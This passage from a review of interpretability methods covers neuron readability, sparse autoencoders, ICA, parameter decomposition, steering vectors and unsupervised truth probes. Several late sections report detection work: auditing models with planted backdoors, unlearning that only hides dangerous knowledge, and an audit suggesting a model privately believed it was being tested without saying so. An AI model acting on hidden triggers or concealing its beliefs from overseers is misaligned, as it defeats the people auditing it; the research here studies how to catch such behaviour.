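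Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, researchers can compare neurons from different layers without learning a new set of axes for each layer.

Facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though no single neuron stored it.

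The 1 percent figure measures something narrower than whether each neuron has one meaning. The "John" neuron contributes only one word, but the tool and the evangelist have little in common except the name. Whether that neuron represents one concept depends on whether we care about the words a model produces or what those words refer to. The name may be the natural unit for predicting the next token, but it clearly isn't enough for finding out what a model has learned about the Gospels.

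### Do people find other axes clearer?

Even if neurons are readable, other directions could be easier to read. The best evidence from human participants comes from image classifiers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three experiments. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, along with nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

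The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates activations as sums of patterns with no negative entries. In the first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed just by noticing that one set showed monkeys and the other didn't. The later experiments reduced this problem by using contrasting images from similar categories.

| Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
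|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with learned directions than with neurons every time. Learned directions also became clearer in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. ResNet50 was clearer than VGG16 on learned directions, but the two were about equal on neurons.

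The experiments don't show that a dictionary for a whole layer would be clearer than the layer's neurons. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most and used the direction that was most often the strongest, so they compared the neuron with one part of what it responds to. Participants' accuracy with neurons was also well above chance.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that principal components were also better than neurons for explaining AlexNet. The most important components captured more of what the network does than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret.

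This is compatible with the finding that randomly rotating a layer destroys most of its concept detectors, because neurons can be much more interpretable than random directions and still less interpretable than directions chosen to fit the data. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the rotation test on versions of AlexNet trained on different image collections, and interpretability fell significantly each time.

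These image classifiers are old, and their neurons aren't gated. In Arora and colleagues' language-model tests, neurons did about as well as SAE features, but those tests measured the size of circuits rather than how easily people could understand the units. An experiment like Colin and colleagues', using texts instead of images, would address the disagreement more directly.

### Compression in the stream and in the neurons

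A model could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The argument applies to well-trained models close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features anywhere.

Linsefors's main reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, while each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons that write to it. The neurons' output directions can't all be perpendicular, so they must interfere. Linsefors thinks also having superposition in the neurons would create too much noise, and that the model would probably lose more than it gained by using part of its capacity to correct the errors.

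A rough calculation shows how quickly noise builds up. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction to a 4,096-dimensional stream. Each typically contributes about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, along a later neuron's input direction. The contributions have random signs, so their total is typically about √1,000/64, or 0.49. This is about half of what the later neuron would receive from a vector of length 1 pointing exactly along its input direction.

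Linsefors also cites VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons, which suggests that the blocks have enough neurons for everything they compute. But the components needn't line up with single neurons, just as the dog and car directions didn't line up with the turned axes.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), however, write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context.

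Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, knowing those meanings and the model's weights would not be enough to work out its circuits. We can calculate how strongly one unit directly affects a later one from the first unit's output direction and the second's input direction. But because so many directions share the residual stream, two units can appear strongly connected even when the connection is useless or harms the model's predictions. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Researchers would therefore also have to check which neurons are active together on real text.

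## What if a concept is not a single direction?

Reading SAE features and neurons' output directions as concepts relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space:

x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction for concept i and sᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) quotes a formulation by Chris Olah that consists of two claims.

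1. Composition is addition. The network represents informal feedback by adding a vector for "feedback" to a vector for "informal style".
2. Intensity is scaling. A stronger or more certain feature has a longer vector. If a text probably refers to Monday but is ambiguous, the Monday vector is shorter.

*What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* points out that researchers use the term "linear representation" for at least three different things. One common test is whether a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, can detect when a concept is present. A concept can pass this test even if one or both of Olah's claims are false. Hewitt also credits Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) with distinguishing the strong hypothesis that all features are linear from the weak one that only some are.

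### Days of the week on a ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some features need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and features for two dog breeds might never be active together.

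A circle is irreducible. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, its second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are dependent. They stay dependent however the axes are rotated, because the circle keeps the same shape. Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how dependent the coordinates remain under the rotation that makes them least dependent, and how many points lie close to a single line.

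They looked for such features by grouping SAE directions with high cosine similarity and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed rings of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, each in calendar order. Experiments that changed the activations suggested that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the weekday and month rings for calendar arithmetic. However, a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, so a model doesn't necessarily calculate with a ring found in its activations.

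Linear probes still work when points lie on a ring. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a probe that measures how far each point lies along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days.

### Why a sparse dictionary cuts up a ring

Now suppose that activations can fall anywhere on the ring. An SAE with four directions (right, up, left and down) can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two active directions. A point at 45 degrees needs two entries of about 0.71, which add about 1.41 to an L1 penalty. With a direction at 45 degrees, the same point would need one entry of 1, which would add only 1 to the penalty.

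More directions also help if only one can be active at a time, because each point is then closer to a direction.

| Evenly spaced directions | Average squared error with one active | Highest L1 cost of an exact code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 1.11 |
| 14 | 1.7% | 1.03 |
| 28 | 0.4% | 1.01 |

Dividing the ring further therefore continues to improve a large SAE, although each further division helps less. The position of the cuts is also arbitrary, since rotating all the directions together gives an equally good dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this arbitrariness contributes to the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds.

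### Do SAEs capture curved shapes?

Bhalla and colleagues study *manifolds*, meaning curved, low-dimensional shapes such as rings and spheres. They model an activation vector as the sum of points from a few manifolds and distinguish three ways an SAE can represent each manifold.

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape, and the same features are active everywhere on it.
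- In *shattering*, different features cover different parts, with little overlap.
- In *dilution*, many overlapping features are active, and no small group accounts for the shape.

In a test on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, capture worked best when the SAE used about four features per input. Using many more led to dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well but showed dilution, needing many more features for each shape than the shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some features whose activation repeated every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features could easily miss that it belonged to a representation of time.

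Grouping the features afterwards can recover some of the shapes. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to switch on together and which exclude each other, after accounting for how common each feature is. On nine features from three known shapes, this separated the shapes much better than the cosine similarity that Engels and colleagues had used. It also found a group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

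### Is the weekday ring continuous?

A ring can be drawn through the activations for the seven weekdays even if the network doesn't use the space between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses that space by moving weekday activations around the ring. In layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. In layer 28, close to the output, the same movement had a smoother effect. Bhalla and colleagues also found a smooth change in the output between Wednesday and Thursday, but these results suggest that such a change is weak evidence for a continuous representation.

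They then looked for something that the gaps might represent. They tested time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that early times shift a weekday towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

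Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. They moved inwards as the day became less certain, and were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely. Olah's second claim predicts this, so the best-known counterexample to one-dimensional features also supports part of the linear hypothesis.

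If weekdays are seven separate states, an SAE with one feature per day isn't breaking up anything continuous, although a list of its features would leave out the order of the days. Weekdays may be a special case because the concept is discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### One vector that steers for four tasks

Hewitt's counterexamples concern *steering vectors*, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model for four different tasks, including writing negative responses. The task depends only on the number that multiplies the vector. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer for different tasks, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

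A few ReLU units are enough to show how the first result is possible. Let h be the length of the added vector, and suppose a later layer computes

ReLU(h − 1) − 2·ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 3).

This is 1 when h is 2, and 0 when h is below 1 or above 3. Other units could respond to other ranges of h, so different lengths could trigger different behaviours. Similarly, if each of two vectors contributes 1 to a unit that computes ReLU(input − 1.5), the unit responds only when both are present.

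These results refute both the idea that a direction has the same meaning whatever its length and the idea that adding two steering vectors always combines their effects. They don't rule out the weak version of the hypothesis, as Hewitt acknowledges. Linear probes also remain useful, because they test whether information is present in the model's own activations, while steering tests how later layers respond to an added vector.

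One objection is that gradient descent found unnatural vectors that reveal little about how models represent concepts. Hewitt replies that SAE directions and differences between average activations aren't obviously more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. That is a good reason to test every steering vector at the strengths and in the combinations people will use. But steering well doesn't make a vector natural, and the trained vectors are evidence of how the model represents concepts only if they resemble activations that ordinary text produces.

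Steering vectors and SAE features also often give different directions for the same concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used four methods to make steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, then broke the vectors down into SAE features. The feature that matched the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time. We can't tell from this result whether the vectors or the features are closer to what the model uses.

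### Choosing axes by their effect on the next layer

Activation statistics can't show whether a direction affects the rest of the network. Activations may vary widely along a direction that has no effect on later layers.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, chose axes by their effects instead. Their method works backwards from the last layer.

1. Whiten each layer's activations, and drop directions with almost no variance.
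2. Compute the Jacobian that links this layer's activations to the next layer's features.
3. Turn the axes to the Jacobian's *singular vectors*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer. Drop those with almost no effect, and scale the rest by their importance.

Whitening does not determine the rotation. ICA chooses it by looking for non-Gaussian directions, whereas this method uses the next layer. For example, if the next layer computes only x₁ + x₂, the method keeps the direction (1, 1)/√2 and drops (1, −1)/√2.

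In small networks for modular addition and image classification, the method found more features that mattered to the computation than PCA did. The image classifier's features also had sparser connections. In two small language models, however, the connections remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components, possibly because the method can't find more features than there are dimensions.

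### Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the input lies along v and writes that amount along u. There can be more components than dimensions, so the method allows for superposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPD, the version of this method that Linsefors cited. VPD looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. A second network estimates which components matter for each token. Training then switches off the others, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in the most damaging combinations that a search can find, and the model's output should stay nearly the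 same.

These requirements discourage the method from splitting a ring of concepts into one component per concept. Suppose a matrix copies a plane in which the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. If we used one component per day, each reading and writing along that day's direction, the seven together would multiply every vector in the plane by 3.5. If we shrink them so that they add up to the original matrix, the Monday component alone returns a vector only 0.29 times as long as the Monday input. Two perpendicular components would copy the plane exactly, but any perpendicular pair in the plane would work, so the choice of axes would still be arbitrary.

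Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD used about 10,000 components, and an average of 205 of them mattered for each token. When they gave VPD eight times as much capacity, the number of components in use barely changed. But for *transcoders*, which are SAE-like networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input, the number of features grew almost in proportion to capacity.

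VPD can also split up attention layers, where one computation may be spread over several heads. One pair of components made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution stopped this behaviour in all of them.

The decomposition still leaves out a lot. With only the important components switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12 percent of its training. Switching off some combinations of supposedly unimportant components also changed the output substantially. The KL divergence was 0.83 for combinations found after 20 search steps and 25 for those found after 160.

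A later comparison in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) suggests that VPD was not ready for use at scale, although the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues tested VPD and their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts that activated a component and one that activated a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

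| Model | VPD | Transcoder | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 54% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 29% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 60% | 57% |

ASPD uses the same sparse code for activations and weights. Each entry in the code represents a feature, as in an SAE, and also switches one weight component on or off. ASPD trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas VPD trains its components using the output of the whole model.

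ASPD partly returns to activation statistics, which may give it an advantage on a test of whether the texts that activate a component have something in common. But its components also did better than VPD's when Cao and colleagues edited the weights. In Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD components chosen for their effect on one feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, while the same procedure with VPD was no more selective than random removal.

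ASPD doesn't require that unused components be removable in any combination, or that the components add up to the original weights. The argument that parameter decomposition avoids cutting up a ring therefore doesn't apply to it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes an alternative that takes less compute. It keeps VPD's requirements but is used to find only the components that a model uses on a chosen set of data.

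### Why good features can have unreadable connections

Even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them could be hard to interpret, because some of the directions that share the residual stream partly align by chance. In a space with 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, ignoring the sign. But if we compare one direction with 4,096 others, the best match will typically have a cosine of about 0.22. The strongest connection may therefore be due to chance. Researchers call connections that are useless or harmful to the model *interference weights*.

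Turner and colleagues found a clear example in a one-layer language model with a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. In the input "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN" and the next should be "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this connection, so it does little harm to the predictions. Input and output tokens have known meanings, so a bad choice of features can't explain the result.

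The paper rewrites the whole model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which turns 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. It then measures how much each connection changes the output and estimates, for a sample of them, whether removing the connection would raise or lower the loss. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

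Removing the 70 percent of connections with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01, but still left about 100 million connections in a tiny model. Keeping only 1 percent of the connections, roughly the original number of weights, seriously damaged the model's predictions.

Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give sparser connections, but they expect the components found by parameter decomposition to interfere in similar ways. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that interference was their main reason for tracing circuits on one prompt at a time, which shows only the connections active on that prompt. Cao and colleagues similarly rank connections between weight components by multiplying the match between two components' directions by a measure of how strongly the two are active on the same tokens. A chance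 match between components that are never active on the same tokens therefore scores zero.

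## What have label-free methods revealed in trained models, and is it useful?

A few directions with a clear meaning may be enough to detect a concept in a text or to change what a model writes. Many uses of interpretability, like these, don't require a complete map of the model's circuits. But someone who already knows which concept they want can collect labelled examples and train a classifier, so label-free methods are worth using only if they take less work or find concepts that nobody thought to label.

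### Matching axes in seven languages

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on word embeddings for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each language's embeddings came from separate texts and had 300 dimensions. They took 50,000 words per language and used translations only to check whether the axes matched.

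Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. A word usually combined a few axes. In another set of English embeddings, for example, "ferrari" had high values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

Principal components matched much less clearly. This makes sense if the seven clouds of points have similar streaks but different amounts of spread along them, since only PCA depends on the spread. But the plots show only the 100 axes that matched best, so we can learn little from them about the other 200.

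Yamagiwa and colleagues found similar matches between word embeddings and the language model BERT, and among five image models. They also matched image axes to word axes, which is less surprising because their reference image model had learned to align images with text.

ICA can also show how an embedding model arranges pairs of related texts. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, measured how much the two texts in each pair differ along each of 32 components. If a model stores language along one direction, an English sentence and its French translation should differ mainly along one component. The researchers compared the concentration of these differences in 25 models with the models' benchmark scores. They also tried a measure that ignores axes, the share of nearest neighbours the two texts have in common.

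| Pairs of texts | Rank correlation with scores, ICA | Rank correlation with scores, shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and answers | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Documents and summaries | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| French texts that contradict each other | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The axes add something for the contradictory texts, but for the other two tasks the distances between points predict the scores better.

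### Getting ICA to work on language models

Liu and Han fitted ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million token positions per layer. They made three changes to address the convergence failures described earlier.

1. They divided every activation vector by its length before whitening. A few tokens have enormous activations, and a vector 20 times as long as usual counts 400 times as much in the covariance matrix. In GPT-2, this change raised the number of layers that converged from two to eight, out of 12.
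2. FastICA normally finishes only when every component has stopped changing. They also accepted a layer if 95 percent of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. This brought the number of layers to ten.
3. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

Random directions in the activations were close to Gaussian, while the ICA components were strongly non-Gaussian. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so this mainly shows that the search worked. The SAE directions fell in between, which is more interesting because SAEs are not trained to find non-Gaussian directions.

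Chance probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-2. In a whitened space with 768 dimensions, a typical point lies √768 from the origin. With a million points, aiming a direction straight at one of them would add about 768²/1,000,000, or 0.6, to its excess kurtosis. Four components that Liu and Han describe in detail have excess kurtosis between 23 and 298.

### How much context a component needs

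A direction could be non-Gaussian because it responds to one rare word or to a rare topic. To tell these apart, Liu and Han collected around 20 examples that strongly activated each component. They gave the model only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest and had the same sign. The average number of tokens this took is the component's *effective receptive field*.

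A component for the word "after" needed one token of context, while one that responds when a text repeats the form of an earlier section header needed 7.7 on average. Early layers contained mostly components that needed little context, and those that needed the most were often most common in the middle layers.

More strongly non-Gaussian components tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that earlier work found features with high kurtosis easier to describe because their trigger is usually visible in the last few words. Kurtosis is therefore a poor guide to importance, since ranking components by it would tend to put single words ahead of topics.

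### Can people tell what the components mean?

Liu and Han sampled 50 stable components from each model, and expert annotators described the side of each component with the strongest example. The annotators were highly confident about 127 of the 150 descriptions and found eight components unclear. The largest groups were components for particular words (54) and short phrases (33), and others tracked topics, positions or repetition.

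A second expert then wrote new prompts to test the 127 confident descriptions. The tests fully supported 121 and partly supported the other six. For example, a GPT-2 component described as "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a tip about when to fight a dragon in a team game, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner.

These tests are more convincing than a list of similar-looking examples. But the second expert had seen the first expert's description. Also, nobody ran the same procedure on random directions or SAE features, so we don't know how many random directions would have passed.

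The components also show why annotators must consider only what the model has read so far. In one passage that uses "bank" four times, GPT-2's finance components were active at the last "bank", although the sentence goes on to describe a bank of earth beside a river. This was reasonable, because the preceding words had mentioned a bank with counters and vaults and the model had not yet reached "of earth".

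### Axes for images inside language models

Vision-language models cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a *visual token*, which passes through the same layers that process text. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida et al., 2026) ran ICA on visual tokens from 740 photographs in three such models. Some axes responded to broccoli or zebras, and others to one corner of the image or to black regions regardless of the object.

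Tools that translate directions into words, such as the logit lens, could easily miss an axis for the upper left of an image. In Qwen3-VL, such position axes became more common in deeper layers, while object axes became rarer. The other two models didn't show the same rise in position axes.

The trends across layers are more trustworthy than the individual axes. Han and Zhang's result for varimax suggests that 740 components need roughly 740², or about 550,000, data points, but the photographs gave only about 196,000 visual tokens for Qwen3-VL. Kitano and colleagues repeated the analysis with different seeds, but only with 74 components. They found similar trends across layers, but note that individual components may change.

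### ICA compared with SAEs and PCA

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, trains a classifier on only the few features that best separate texts with and without a concept, much as Herbst and colleagues did with neurons. ICA did about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA, so non-Gaussian directions seem more useful for sparse probing than directions with a large spread.

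The second test removes the features most closely linked to one category, such as world news. If the features are good, removing them should affect a classifier for that category much more than classifiers for other categories. ICA did better than SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs caught up as the number grew. Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone, because its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

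ICA and SAEs find some related directions. The GPT-2 ICA component for "after" has a cosine of 0.44 with the closest SAE direction. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 30,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Other ICA components had no close SAE match.

ICA can't return more components than there are dimensions, so it can't replace a large dictionary, but it takes less computation than training SAEs. Training Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs, took over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. Researchers could run ICA first and use it to decide where an SAE would be worth training.

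### Why a trained classifier is hard to beat

Sparse probing restricts the classifier to a few features. An ordinary linear probe can use all of them, and it can find the same direction however we rotate the activations, so good axes don't help it. An SAE may make probing harder, because its code leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), fits this argument. The researchers trained classifiers on SAE features and on raw activations for 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where SAEs might have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and picking the best method by validation score gave no consistent improvement. SAE features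 also helped uncover mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods could too.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported that SAE-based probes were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

Axes do matter when a method handles each coordinate separately. For example, *max-pooling* summarises a text by taking the largest value of each coordinate over all its tokens. Suppose one token mentions a dog and another mentions a car, with activations (5, 0) and (0, 5). Max-pooling gives (5, 5), so both concepts are still visible. On the turned axes from the first section, the two tokens are (4, −3) and (3, 4), and max-pooling gives (4, 4). Turning this back to the original axes gives (0.8, 5.6), where the car is still visible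 but the dog has almost disappeared.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that linear probes trained on max-pooled SAE features did better than probes trained on raw activations. When there is computation to spare, however, it recommends describing the task to the model in a prompt and training a probe on the resulting activations.

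### Steering a model

SAEs also did badly in early comparisons of ways to steer a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on two Gemma 2 models. Asking for a concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs were far behind. SAEs also did worse at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods simply subtracted the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it.

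Part of the problem was how researchers chose the SAE features. A feature's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, but steering depends on what the feature does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, found that few features score highly on both. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which made it competitive with methods that use labels. The dispute continues, and *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a reply to *AxBench* whose title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

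Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models using the output directions of neurons. They chose neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. This steering worked about as well as trained methods and required no extra training.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are most useful to someone who can describe what to look for but has no examples yet.

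### Finding problems that nobody has labelled

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for in a model, so they can't train a classifier to find it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested models in which other researchers had planted hidden behaviours, such as a *backdoor*, a harmful response to a secret trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. But models with one narrow, planted behaviour may be easier to audit than ordinary ones, because finetuning on a single theme could leave an unusually clear trace.

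*Watch the Weights* (2025) studied finetuned models released by companies and research groups. It subtracted the original model's weights from the finetuned model's and took the singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions that finetuning changed most. This revealed, without access to the training data, that one model's finetuning had focused on marketing strategies and another's on prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

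Both studies also examined *unlearning*, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *Watch the Weights* could detect when a model was dealing with a topic it had been trained to forget with up to 95 percent accuracy, and could steer some models into recovering what they had supposedly forgotten. A classifier trained only on the models' answers would have had little chance of finding this hidden knowledge.

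Researchers can still use labels after finding features without them. In June 2026, Anthropic researchers described how they usually use SAEs. They find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important features that are active in it, and use those features as probes on other transcripts to check whether what they found holds up.

A label-free method can describe activations in words instead of finding axes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked such findings with other methods, which is important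 because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

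### Chess ideas that people may have lacked

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. It may therefore have concepts that no chess player could have labelled. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in four steps.

1. They let AlphaZero search ahead from a position, and took one line of play that it preferred and others that it rated lower.
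2. They looked for a direction along which the activations for the preferred line score higher at every step. Of all such directions, they chose the one whose weights have the smallest total absolute value, which favours directions that use few units.
3. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions.
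4. They kept only concepts that patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns in human games could.

The second step depends on the axes, because a rotation changes the sum of the weights' absolute values. It also uses AlphaZero's search to sort the examples, so the method needs no human labels but uses more than the shape of the activations.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve example positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, although nobody had explained the concepts in words.

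This is encouraging evidence that a label-free method can find something experts can learn from. But with only four players and no control group, it's hard to tell how much they learned about the particular concepts and how much about AlphaZero's general style. A concept that is rare in one collection of human games could also be familiar to some players.

### Looking for truth without labels

A method for finding out what a language model takes to be true would be especially useful for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

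CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It records the model's activations for both and normalises the two sets separately, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "yes". It then trains a linear probe whose output p lies between 0 and 1, by minimising the average over questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the loss includes a second term that is small when either output is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

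The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true". On ten datasets and six models, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to give wrong answers.

Many other properties have the same consistency as truth. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe has zero loss but outputs only a question's group. To test whether this happens in practice, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews that were to be classified as "positive" or "negative". A probe that ignores the film and sorts the reviews by the added word can still have zero loss.

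| Added word | Answer in the text | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | Positive | 1 |
| Banana | Negative | 0 |
| Shed | Positive | 0 |
| Shed | Negative | 1 |

To produce this pattern, a linear probe needs a direction for the combination of "banana" and "positive", because adding their separate directions isn't enough. Truth has the same form, since it depends on whether the answer in the text matches the correct one. The theorem allows any probe, so it did not establish whether real activations also contain such directions for meaningless words.

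When random words were added to film reviews, CCS probes mostly learned to sort the reviews by the random word instead of by whether the reviewer liked the film. Simpler label-free methods, such as taking the first principal component of the differences between the two texts in each contrast pair, failed in the same way. A classifier trained on labelled reviews was still accurate, so the information about the reviewer's opinion remained, but the random word had become the most prominent way to divide the reviews in two.

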